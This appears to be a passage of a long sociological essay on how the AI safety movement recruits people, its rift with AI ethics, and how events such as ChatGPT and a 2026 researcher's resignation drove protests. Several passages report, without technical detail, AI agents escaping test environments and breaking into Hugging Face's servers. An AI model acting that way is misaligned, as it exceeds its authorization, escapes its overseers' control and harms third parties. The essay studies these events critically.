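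Rehman thinks extinction could come within two years. For someone who believes that, suspending a degree is a much smaller sacrifice than it looks to other people, because there may be no career to use it in. Explanations based on biographical availability assume that people's commitments are already in place when they decide whether to join, but Rehman formed the belief first and then dropped the commitment. Hers is a single case that a journalist picked for a feature, and a student can still pause a degree more easily than a parent can stop paying a mortgage. But it suggests that availability is partly a result of conviction.

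Insiders who dissent can lose the most, though some have left on their own terms. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described staff at leading companies quitting in protest or going public with their fears that February, including an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry.

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they published a letter denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They also wrote that OpenAI's communication about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

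Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, also reports a claim in the letter that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

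OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company called the researchers' conduct a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say which information it meant, so outsiders have no good way to judge between the two accounts.

If OpenAI is right, a critic who kept to the confidentiality rules would have been safe. But McAdam defines risk as the danger people expect, and staff who are unsure what the rules allow may expect a lot of it. The researchers have an obvious interest in saying that staff are afraid to speak out, though that fear would be a reasonable response to three sudden dismissals.

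High pay makes safety jobs at companies attractive, but it also gives researchers more to lose if they fall out with their employer. In most theories of recruitment, people make sacrifices when they join a movement, but a well-paid safety researcher makes them later, if at all.

### Does free time explain who joins?

If availability affects who joins AI safety, the field should have many people with few commitments. It recruits heavily among students and people early in their careers, although the 2025 headcount doesn't record ages. A full-time fellowship of about three months, often in Berkeley or London, is much easier for someone without children. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* mentions fellows who quit their jobs to switch into AI safety, a risk fewer parents can take.

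Fellowship programs influence who can join through the terms they set. Free housing helps a 23-year-old more than it helps a homeowner, and a part-time remote course would suit a different group. Retired engineers have as much free time as students do, but a program meant to train researchers for long careers has little reason to recruit them. Age is the strongest evidence that availability affects who joins, but its effect depends on what the programs offer.

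Biographical availability explains applicants' education less well. In the cohort before summer 2026, 28% of MATS applicants were at doctoral level, up from 20% three cohorts earlier, and only 2% had no college education. People with doctorates usually have other careers open to them, so they tend to have more to give up than undergraduates. A simpler explanation is that most of the positions are for research that requires technical training.

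The gender gap also begins before the programs select anyone. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* counts 918 men, 430 women and 25 non-binary people among the summer 2026 applicants with a recorded gender. Mentors judged 8.3% of the men and 7.0% of the women good enough to admit, a difference that could easily be chance. Selection at MATS therefore can't explain why two-thirds of the pool is male. There is also little reason to think that young men have enough extra free time, compared with young women, to explain it. A more likely cause is that many applicants come from computer science, which is mostly male.

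Availability hardly varies by place, because students everywhere have free summers. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, the field's funders and researchers live and work in a handful of buildings in a few cities, mostly in the Bay Area and London. Leading AI companies and many of the nonprofits are there, so pay and networks would both draw recruits to the same places. Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for the research group Dovetail, told Transformer that the applicants he didn't know were each "literally a random person from the internet" and that it was much easier to take someone he already knew.

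MATS has data on two of McAdam's other factors, personal ties and past involvement. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors put 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organization on their lists, compared with 7.2% of those without one. Personal ties seem to matter here as they did in Mississippi. But MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that the number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in predicted their success only slightly better than a coin toss.

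McAdam's no-shows decided for themselves not to go, while most unsuccessful MATS applicants would presumably have gone if they had been accepted. A friend in the movement gave a Freedom Summer volunteer courage or a sense of obligation, whereas a referee in AI safety gives a mentor a reason to trust an applicant they don't know.

Referees might know which applicants are good. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that fellows with an AI safety referee later got slightly higher ratings from their mentors, 7.65 out of 10 compared with 7.31, which is some evidence against favoritism. But the sample had only 86 fellows, and among the 59 with full review scores, knowing the referee's type did not improve predictions of these ratings. Other parts of the selection look more arbitrary. MATS (2026) reports that a standard coding test predicted admission in three cohorts but did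 not predict how well mentors thought the fellows did.

Pay is harder to test, because nobody has published a comparison of what recruits earned with what they turned down. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* looked at more than 600 alumni of several fellowships and found that most of those working in AI safety were at nonprofits. That is a little surprising if they came for the money, since AI companies can usually pay more. But the author assembled the results quickly from LinkedIn profiles, and some alumni may have wanted a company job and failed to get one.

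### Paid places and sincere belief

With more than 17 applicants for every offer, MATS has no shortage of people who want to work on AI safety. This fits McCarthy and Zald's view that willing supporters are common and resources scarce. Kidd, however, describes mentors as the scarce resource. A donor can double the number of stipends in a year but can't produce experienced researchers that quickly.

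It is also unclear how many applicants have been persuaded by the case for AI safety. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 30 said the program had strengthened their resume and 32 said it had improved their skills. Someone who cares only about a career in machine learning could want both benefits.

MATS tries to screen applicants for their beliefs. It asks them to rank the risks from AI and scores how closely their answers match a reference ranking. Mentors listed 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. The score mattered less among applicants who reached mentor review, and a high score may partly reflect how much someone has read. Still, if programs favor people who already share their priorities, agreement within the field is weaker evidence that its arguments persuade open-minded people.

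Better evidence of persuasion comes from people who gave something up, such as Rehman or the employees who resigned in protest. Their sacrifices show that they were sincere, though not that they were right. A fellow who accepts $19,200 and a free room in Berkeley may be just as convinced, but nobody can tell that from the decision to accept.

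## The split between AI safety and AI ethics

Many researchers who study harm from AI would probably score badly on MATS's test of how applicants rank AI risks. They work on discrimination, surveillance, privacy and the treatment of workers who label data, and they usually call their field AI ethics. They and AI safety researchers both want to protect people from AI, but the two groups rarely work together and are often on bad terms.

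Resource mobilization theory doesn't explain the split well, since two small groups with similar aims should gain from pooling their resources. Sociologists turned to collective identity partly to fill gaps like this.

### Who counts as one of us

Collective identity is a group's shared sense of who "we" are. The Italian sociologist Alberto Melucci argued that this sense emerges as people in a movement keep negotiating what they want, how to get it and what stands in their way. In a 2001 review of the research, Francesca Polletta and James Jasper defined collective identity as an individual's cognitive, moral and emotional connection with a wider community. They thought it could help explain why people work for a cause when they could leave the work to others, but warned that scholars were using it to explain too much.

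Every "we" leaves somebody out. Thomas Gieryn coined the term boundary work in 1983 for the ways scientists separate science from what they regard as non-science. He argued that they draw the line differently depending on what they want from it. His account covers three aims:

- **Expansion** means claiming authority over a subject that others control. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was practical when he compared it with religion, and that it was theoretical when he compared it with engineering.
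- **Expulsion** means driving out rivals who claim to belong. Anatomists in Edinburgh did this to the phrenologists, who read character from the shape of the skull.
- **Protection of autonomy** means keeping outsiders from controlling or blaming the field. American scientists did this in the early 1980s, when they argued that leaks of military value to the Soviet Union came mostly from sources other than open research.

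Expulsion is easy to find on both sides of the AI divide. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes safety researchers who dismiss ethics work as non-technical, and ethics researchers who accuse the founders of AI safety of malign intent. Other researchers avoid the subject, or attend the same conferences but talk past each other. The paper recommends working on problems that both sides already study, such as how to explain an AI system's decisions.

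Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that list which dangerous abilities would trigger extra precautions. According to *Whose Safety?*, these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and most have no trigger for discrimination. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. A company that adopts such a framework expands one community's authority by using that community's definition of "safety" to govern its products.

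That meaning is narrower than the definition of AI safety as any work to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people think they use from the one that actually guides them. Many safety researchers would probably accept the broad definition, but in practice they treat research on biased algorithms and privacy breaches as marginal or as part of another field. The AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, says it exists mainly because powerful AI with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk civilization has ever faced. Some researchers use "AI safety" interchangeably with "AGI safety", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most intellectual work.

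Harding and Kirk-Giannini also found a different way of restricting the field, which is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. That would exclude proposals to license powerful models and Bostrom's philosophical arguments, so it doesn't serve the interests of the field's founders.

They took their evidence from prominent definitions and mission statements rather than a systematic sample. Still, they make a good case that the choice of definition matters, because it affects whom policymakers consult. They want the field to adopt the broad definition. Even that wouldn't cover all of AI ethics, as they acknowledge, because some of it concerns questions that aren't mainly about reducing harm, such as whether a company's power is legitimate or what justice requires for people already harmed.

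### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics researchers work, which mission statements can't show. They posted the study in December 2025 and published it at a conference in 2026.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, and one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics. The remaining 9.5% were mixed. Roytburg and Miller gave authors the same labels by combining the scores of each author's papers. They then built a coauthorship network of 4,564 authors, leaving out anyone with a single paper.

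In one study, 83.1% of collaborations were between two authors from the same side. If authors in two groups of these sizes had paired up at random, the figure would be about 51%.

That is a large difference, but the labels exaggerate it. Roytburg and Miller describe the collaborators as exclusively focused on safety or ethics, yet 51% of the authors in the network have a mixed record. The percentages they report for safety, ethics and the whole network match exactly if the calculation used only two groups. So they seem either to have left out the mixed authors, in which case the result covers fewer than half of the people, or to have assigned each of them to a side. But a single stray keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed, so the 51% probably overstates how many people work on both.

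Co-authors' labels would also tend to match even if nobody avoided the other side, because any paper they share helps determine both labels. Roytburg and Miller checked their results by shuffling the labels at random among the authors, but this can't correct for the built-in match because shuffling removes it.

They also traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and reported that a few people hold the two sides together. The shuffled labels are a more useful comparison here:

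| Measure | Actual network | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five links | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest chains that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest chains that run through the best-connected 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |

Most of the chains do pass through the top 1%, about 46 people. But nearly as many would if the two groups were chosen at random, because a few prolific authors connect almost everyone in the network. Roytburg and Miller call the connection fragile because the top 1%'s share falls to zero once they remove the 100 best-connected authors, but it also falls to zero in the shuffled network. The five-link result is better evidence of a gap between the fields, though a modest one.

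The study measures collaboration, not citation, so it can't show whether the two sides read each other's work. It also omits preprints and forum posts, where much safety research appears. The safety researchers it covers are the more academic ones, and those who publish only on LessWrong may be further from AI ethics.

### What the two sides publish

*Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Oduro, compares the content of the papers. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, with a narrower definition of safety that covers work on highly capable systems. By that definition, only 0.5% of the papers that the conferences accepted in 2020 were about safety. Five years later the share was 6.4%, slightly more than the 6.0% for ethics.

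About 97% of the safety papers and about two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language processing. Separate conferences therefore can't be the whole reason the two sides rarely collaborate.

AI safety and AI ethics papers differ more in subject than in venue. About 78% of ethics abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11% of safety abstracts. This is partly because Silva and Oduro usually counted social bias in language models as ethics. More surprisingly, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrusted AI, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological weapons. Most safety papers were about interpretability, attacks on models or training models to behave well. Researchers may do that work because they fear a catastrophe, but much of it could be useful to ethics researchers.

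Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found signs of convergence in another set of 3,550 papers. The titles and abstracts of the two fields have become more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike.

### The argument from eugenics

The most hostile boundary work concerns AI safety's origins. In 2024 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres published a paper about what they call the TESCREAL bundle, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru is a computer scientist who left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement, which gives great weight to the distant future.

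*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's argument. Early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by influencing who had children. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, which aims to go beyond human limits, and later transhumanists hoped to do so with genetic engineering and AI. Gebru and Torres call this a second wave of eugenics. They say its descendants kept the first wave's preoccupation with IQ and many of its prejudices. They trace both the hope that AGI will create a paradise and the fear that it will kill everyone to the same tradition.

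Much of the evidence consists of personal links. Torres cited Bostrom as an example at an event transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Bostrom is a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement of the 1990s and helped found longtermism, and his Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. His first paper on existential risk defined the term by reference to transhumanist goals.

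Gebru and Torres mainly criticized the race to build AGI, and their bundle includes people who want to build it faster. They accept that many people working on AGI don't hold these beliefs. *Whose Safety?* (November 2026) directs the argument more specifically at AI safety, and claims that the field's neglect of anti-Black racism follows from its intellectual roots.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan finds the label useful for pointing out premises shared by people who disagree about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay would cause deaths. Yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that human minds are not special. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of the TESCREAL beliefs as if they held them all. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* also objects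 to grouping diverse ideas under one label.

Brennan argues that the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who thinks AI could cause extinction within 30 years will worry about it, whatever their philosophy. That is true of many people, but one graduate student whom Taillandier and colleagues interviewed had rejected the case for AI safety until he thought about the value of future lives.

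### What an origin can show

An idea with shameful origins can still be true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both committed eugenicists, developed correlation and regression, which researchers now use to detect racial discrimination in algorithms. If roots in eugenics discredited AI safety, they would also discredit much of the research on algorithmic bias.

A field's origins matter more when its members ask to be trusted. If officials can't check a forecast about superhuman AI, they can reasonably ask who made it and which assumptions the forecasters share. Tracing the field's origins can also suggest blind spots to look for.

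Silva and Oduro did look, and to their credit they said in advance which results would count against them. Of their 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. We would expect this if the eugenics account were true, but also if the papers came from engineers who had never heard of transhumanism and were writing abstracts about neural networks. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing safety papers with ordinary machine learning papers. Silva and Oduro recorded mentions of race only in safety and ethics papers, so they have good evidence of neglect but not of its cause.

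Other scholars trace AI safety to more respectable origins. The field has several lines of descent, so each side can choose the one that suits it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces both AI safety and AI ethics to technology ethics, safety engineering and the social study of science. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers and concluded that AI safety naturally extends older work on safe technology. But they searched for words such as "robust" and left out the forums, so they were likely to find work by engineers.

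Gebru and Torres also have an objection to AGI that doesn't depend on any link between AI and eugenics. They argue that engineers test a product against its intended uses, and a system meant to do everything has no definite list of uses to test.

### Boundaries inside AI safety

People in AI safety also distinguish themselves from one another. Since FTX collapsed, many who used to call themselves effective altruists have said only that they work on AI safety. Some think the old label would put off potential allies. Others think they no longer need the philosophy now that it has led them to AI. 80,000 Hours, which used to compare many causes, now concentrates on AI.

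Dropping the effective altruist label may protect AI safety from blame for Bankman-Fried's fraud, but the field is still connected to the movement. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and that METR has hired people from Coefficient and 80,000 Hours. Some effective altruists worry instead that recruits who never learned the philosophy will drift toward working on smaller problems, such as petty scams.

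The boundary between AI safety and AI companies is harder to draw. Many researchers believe they can study the most advanced models only from inside a company, though Transformer found that some employees have little more access than academics do. Critics reply that companies use safety staff for "safety-washing", in which executives warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the right people to build the technology responsibly. Gebru and Torres make almost the same charge, so on this point they agree with some of the people they criticize. People who have left AI companies are also hard to place on one side of the boundary. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the kind of company whose models it evaluates.

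Publishing habits separate AI safety from the rest of academia. AI ethics has had two main peer-reviewed conferences since 2018, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found none devoted only to AI safety. Many safety researchers post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum instead. To join the Alignment Forum, they need "significant trust" from existing members, and a professional job in alignment isn't enough. In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked non-academic safety researchers why they avoided the usual venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy.

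The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now runs a conference for both sides. Roytburg and Miller presented their study there, and they complain that even the conference's call for papers puts safety and ethics in separate tracks.

### Trust inside, doubt outside

This closeness was probably most valuable in the early years. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics regarded the people worried about existential risk as "very fringe". People who joined then could expect little money or prestige, but they gained a group that took the problem seriously. Polletta and Jasper's account of identity fits these recruits better than any theory based on pay.

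Trust also saves time. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a delay he compared to three years elsewhere. A researcher who knows the right people can get comments within days.

Outsiders see the same habits differently. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore published work and reinvent existing methods. Another group of researchers has compared studies of AI scheming to the ape language research of 50 years ago, when scientists hoping to find language were too ready to see it. These researchers take the risk of scheming seriously and want better evidence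 for it.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that tying AI safety to extinction may turn away people who care about safety but doubt the extinction forecasts, and may lead them to resist useful precautions. They don't measure either effect.

When AI safety depended on a handful of donors, seeming odd to everyone else did it little harm. Seeming odd is riskier now that its advocates want governments and voters to act on their advice. So far, though, the field's reputation among computer scientists has improved without much change in its habits. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in academia, and Transformer attributes the growing interest to the idea of transformative AI becoming more mainstream.

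## ChatGPT, the alarms of 2026 and recruitment by shock

Personal ties helped people get into both Freedom Summer and MATS. But some people join a movement without knowing anyone in it, because an event has frightened or disgusted them. Several events in AI may have had this effect, including the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and a researcher's resignation in September 2026.

### Three Mile Island and the recruitment of strangers

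In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and about 150,000 people left the area. The sociologist Edward Walsh studied the surrounding communities and in 1981 described the accident as a suddenly imposed grievance, meaning a harm or threat that a dramatic event places on people. Antinuclear activity around nearby Harrisburg rose sharply afterward, as Koopmans and Duyvendak note in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (1995).

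This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of resource mobilization, which treats discontent as more or less constant, because what changed around Three Mile Island was the discontent.

Walsh still gave resources some role. He acknowledged that some people in the region had organized against nuclear power before the accident. *Emergence of Interest Groups* (1985), a study of conflict over radioactive waste, quotes his view that groups form more easily when "an organized protest ideology is already available". Later research in the area also found that many sympathetic residents left the work to others.

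Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) compared activists from four protest organizations that residents formed after the accident. In two of the communities, recruitment depended less on established social networks.

James Jasper and Jane Poulsen argued more broadly in *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* (1995) that people with no prior ties to a movement can be recruited by a moral shock, an event or piece of information so disturbing that it moves them to act. The shock doesn't have to harm the recruit. Someone who sees a photograph of an experiment on a monkey may join an animal rights group even though the laboratory is no danger to them. Jasper and Poulsen found recruits of this kind in both animal rights and antinuclear groups, though antinuclear protesters more often joined through people they knew.

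Researchers still disagree about how much shocks explain recruitment. Wrenn (2013), in *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*, reviews doubts about whether the emotions that shocks provoke lead people to join. Almeida (2019), however, points to a growing body of research since the late 1990s that treats threats and worsening conditions as primary causes of mobilization.

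### One accident, four countries

The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 was a better test, because a single accident alarmed many countries at once. Koopmans and Duyvendak used newspaper reports to compare antinuclear protest in West Germany, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands. They argue that these countries were in much the same position in the first weeks, since radiation varied widely within each country and changed with the weather. Yet protest surged only in West Germany. Switzerland had a few mass demonstrations, French turnout hardly changed, and the few Dutch rallies drew only a few dozen people.

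West German activists were already campaigning. Less than a month before the accident, 80,000 people had demonstrated in Bavaria against a nuclear fuel reprocessing plant, which the Social Democrats also opposed. The Dutch movement had largely dissolved after a defeat in 1981. With an election coming, the Dutch government quickly postponed its decision on two new power stations, which left protesters with little to demand. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that the accident itself explains little of the difference between countries and political opportunities explain much more.

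In one respect, Chernobyl resembles AI more closely than Three Mile Island does. People can't see radiation, so Europeans learned of the danger from officials and journalists. Similarly, hardly anyone can check for themselves whether an AI system might escape human control.

These cases suggest that a shock needs four things before it recruits anyone: an event, an interpretation of the event as a sign of danger, someone to blame, and an organization ready to receive newcomers. The list combines the findings of these sociologists, none of whom was writing about AI. It is useful mainly for identifying which of the four was missing when an alarming event failed to produce a movement.

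### Whose shock was ChatGPT?

ChatGPT attracted an estimated 100 million users in about two months. Many of them were delighted with it and asked it for poems, recipes and help with homework. A product that people choose to use and enjoy isn't a grievance imposed on them.

Artists and writers did have immediate grievances. They objected that AI companies had used their work without permission, and many feared for their jobs. Their complaints were closer to those of Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns against AI's existing harms, than to the AI safety movement's fear of losing control of AI.

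For AI safety, the most important people to be shocked were specialists who had thought such systems were far away. Unlike casual users, they had earlier forecasts to revise. Hinton told the New York Times in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years off, and that he no longer thought so.

People who already feared advanced AI were another audience. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, had been worried since reading *Superintelligence*, which came out eight years before ChatGPT. He founded PauseAI in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. In McCarthy and Zald's terms, he went from adherent to constituent. The new models, the open letters of that spring, or both may have prompted him.

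PauseAI started as a server on the chat platform Discord, with weekly group calls, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a funding appeal by two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes. They write that most early volunteers were new to organizing and advocacy, which fits Jasper and Poulsen's picture of movements recruiting strangers. But people new to activism may still have friends in AI safety, and PauseAI's German branch finds some of its local leaders through effective altruism and AI safety groups.

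About two years after its founding, PauseAI had just over 600 members. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT by then, so if ChatGPT's release was a shock, it recruited only a tiny share of the people who experienced it. Professional AI safety work also grew after 2022, but people could be paid to do it, so we can't tell from that growth how much of it was due to alarm.

### The summer of 2026 and a resignation

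The incidents of summer 2026 looked more like a suddenly imposed grievance, because they had victims. OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts. Hugging Face was one of the victims. People also already had a way to interpret the incidents, since safety researchers had warned for years that developers might lose control of their AI systems.

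It was harder to turn the incidents into a campaign against someone. The companies had disclosed them voluntarily and paused some tests while they added safeguards. This may have softened public anger, as the Dutch government's postponement did after Chernobyl. Most people had also suffered no harm themselves.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon gave them someone to blame when he announced on X that he had resigned and that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Fortune reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two days later, *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) put the total at 159 million views. X counts a view each time it displays a post,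 so fewer people than that saw his posts, and reading a post takes almost no commitment.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to *Scoop*, an Axios interview (Madison Mills, 2026). Newton lists several reasons to distrust AI companies' warnings, including that the companies may be marketing their products or trying to shape regulation in their own favor. Coxon's departure partly answers this common suspicion, because he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he kept his equity in OpenAI.

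The researcher's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) stresses that he did not call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its rivals, but worried that it would.

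Two current Anthropic employees publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. On September 11, IBTimes' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Joe Benton and Josh Engels were moving into independent safety research.

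Coxon had written that his warning was not a "marketing stunt", but not everyone accepted the story. After Senator Bernie Sanders cited the danger and promised a bill to pause AI development, Bolt (2026) wrote in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, on the conservative site Townhall, that new information raised questions about the resignation.

PauseAI volunteers, including Laiba Rehman, responded with an emergency protest. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) covered a protest outside Downing Street, the British prime minister's office, on September 16, which was probably the same one. It would be hard to organize a demonstration in eight days without volunteers and a mailing list.

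### Why this resignation spread

Researchers had quit over safety before, including one from Anthropic that February, but none of those resignations drew a reaction on this scale. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compares the earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. In Lambert's view, two events in 2026 had since made people readier to react: the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous mathematical problem about fluids.

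OpenAI had also published several blog posts expressing worry the weekend before. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that calls for a slowdown from the heads of leading AI companies kept attention rising after Coxon's post.

If Lambert is right, Coxon's wording was not decisive. The idea that AI could kill everyone was about as old as the field, so framing does not easily explain why the message suddenly worked. A better framing account would be that the messenger had changed, since Coxon had just left the companies he was criticizing and had lost shares by doing so.

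### Did alarmed people join?

Turnout at London protests is the most useful dated evidence, though the estimates are rough. *One year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), written by the group's main organizer before the summer's incidents, gives the earlier figures. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* (CiudadCCS) reported about 1,000 people, most of them young, at a PauseAI march on November 21, while *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (Anadolu Ajansı) reported "hundreds" at the same march. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Jordan Mills, 2026) also gives about 1,000 for November and reports another march in December.

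| Date | Protest | Reported turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | PauseAI UK's largest protest so far | Fewer than 50 |
| February 2026 | PauseAI and Pull the Plug, King's Cross | About 300 (PauseAI) or 500 (Pull the Plug) |
| November 21, 2026 | PauseAI, march to Downing Street | "Hundreds" or about 1,000 |
| December 5, 2026 | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Hundreds |

The November figure is less impressive when compared with the earlier trend. Miller estimated that attendance was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, 300 people in February would have become more than 700 by late November without any shock, and 500 would have become about 1,200. Koopmans and Duyvendak always took the highest estimate in the newspaper when crowd sizes were disputed. By that rule, attendance rose from 500 to 1,000, slightly slower than the earlier trend.

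The comparison changes if it includes only PauseAI's own supporters. The two groups had equal numbers at the February march, so a commenter on Miller's post estimated that about 150 people had come for PauseAI. The trend would then predict fewer than 400 in November, and a turnout of 1,000 would be far above the trend. Miller thought 150 was a bit low, and agreed that nobody should take the seven-month figure too seriously. PauseAI UK was already planning a protest at least twice as large as February's before Coxon resigned.

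Miller explains changes in turnout more simply, by the amount of work that goes into organizing. AI progress continued in February 2025, but attendance at a protest that month was unusually low because Miller was busy and put much less effort into it. On this point, Miller's experience as PauseAI's organizer supports resource mobilization theory.

There is less evidence from sign-ups. Irreplaceable, the nonprofit behind the October rallies, built an online poll around an Anthropic researcher's warning. The poll, *Does This AI Researcher’s Warning Worry You?* (2026), had 122 signers on September 22, against a goal of 5,000. That number seems low two weeks after a post with more than 100 million views, but the poll may have been very new, since its ten most recent signers had all signed within eight minutes.

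Donations are also hard to interpret. Before the summer, PauseAI UK needed about £100,000 a year, and Miller reported raising about £5,000 from individuals after asking for help. A comparable figure for the autumn would show whether frightened people also gave money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that an American political fund opposed to AI regulation received no new donations from July through September, while funds favoring AI safety were gaining. But most of that quarter came before Coxon's post, and large political donors don't usually act on a single alarming message.

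Everyone who applied to MATS for summer 2026 did so before September, so those applications can't show an effect either. Applications to later cohorts will be a better test of commitment than turnout at a march, because applicants are offering months of their time.

Rehman's story doesn't fit recruitment by a single shock. According to Huck, she lost her religious faith, took up biology in the hope of extending human life, and came to fear AI as she learned more about it. She seems to have already been a volunteer when Coxon's resignation gave her something urgent to organize.

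The alarm outlasted the first burst of news. The November march took place more than ten weeks after the resignation, with the October rallies in between. That same week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, had signed a statement on the risks Anthropic was taking. Investors were less troubled, and Anthropic's shares went on sale the next day at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

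Even if the protests continue, turnover among the protesters could be high. Before the summer, Miller counted about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month working behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. Repeating that count in 2027 would show how many of the autumn's recruits had stayed.

### Better machines or more publicity

ChatGPT's release was a bigger change in publicity than in ability. OpenAI already sold developers access to similar models, and the main novelty was a free chat page that anyone could use. GPT-4, released four months later, was clearly more capable. PauseAI was founded soon after GPT-4, which slightly favors ability over publicity as the cause of recruitment, but a single case is weak evidence.

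Coxon's post was almost purely publicity, since it contained no new measurement of what AI could do. The emergency protest followed the post, about seven weeks after the July news of the Hugging Face break-in. If AI's abilities alone moved people to protest, the break-in news should have had more effect than the post.

Miller nonetheless expects AI progress to be PauseAI's main source of growth. In Miller's model, people differ in how much evidence they need before they worry, and most are near the middle of a bell curve. As AI improves, more people pass their threshold. This is plausible, but it doesn't imply the steady doubling Miller hopes for. The number of worried people would rise quickly as the middle of the curve passed its threshold, then more slowly. The model also omits how people find out about progress. Few people test the most advanced systems, so an alarming new ability may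 have little effect until a journalist or a former employee explains it.

### What a shock costs

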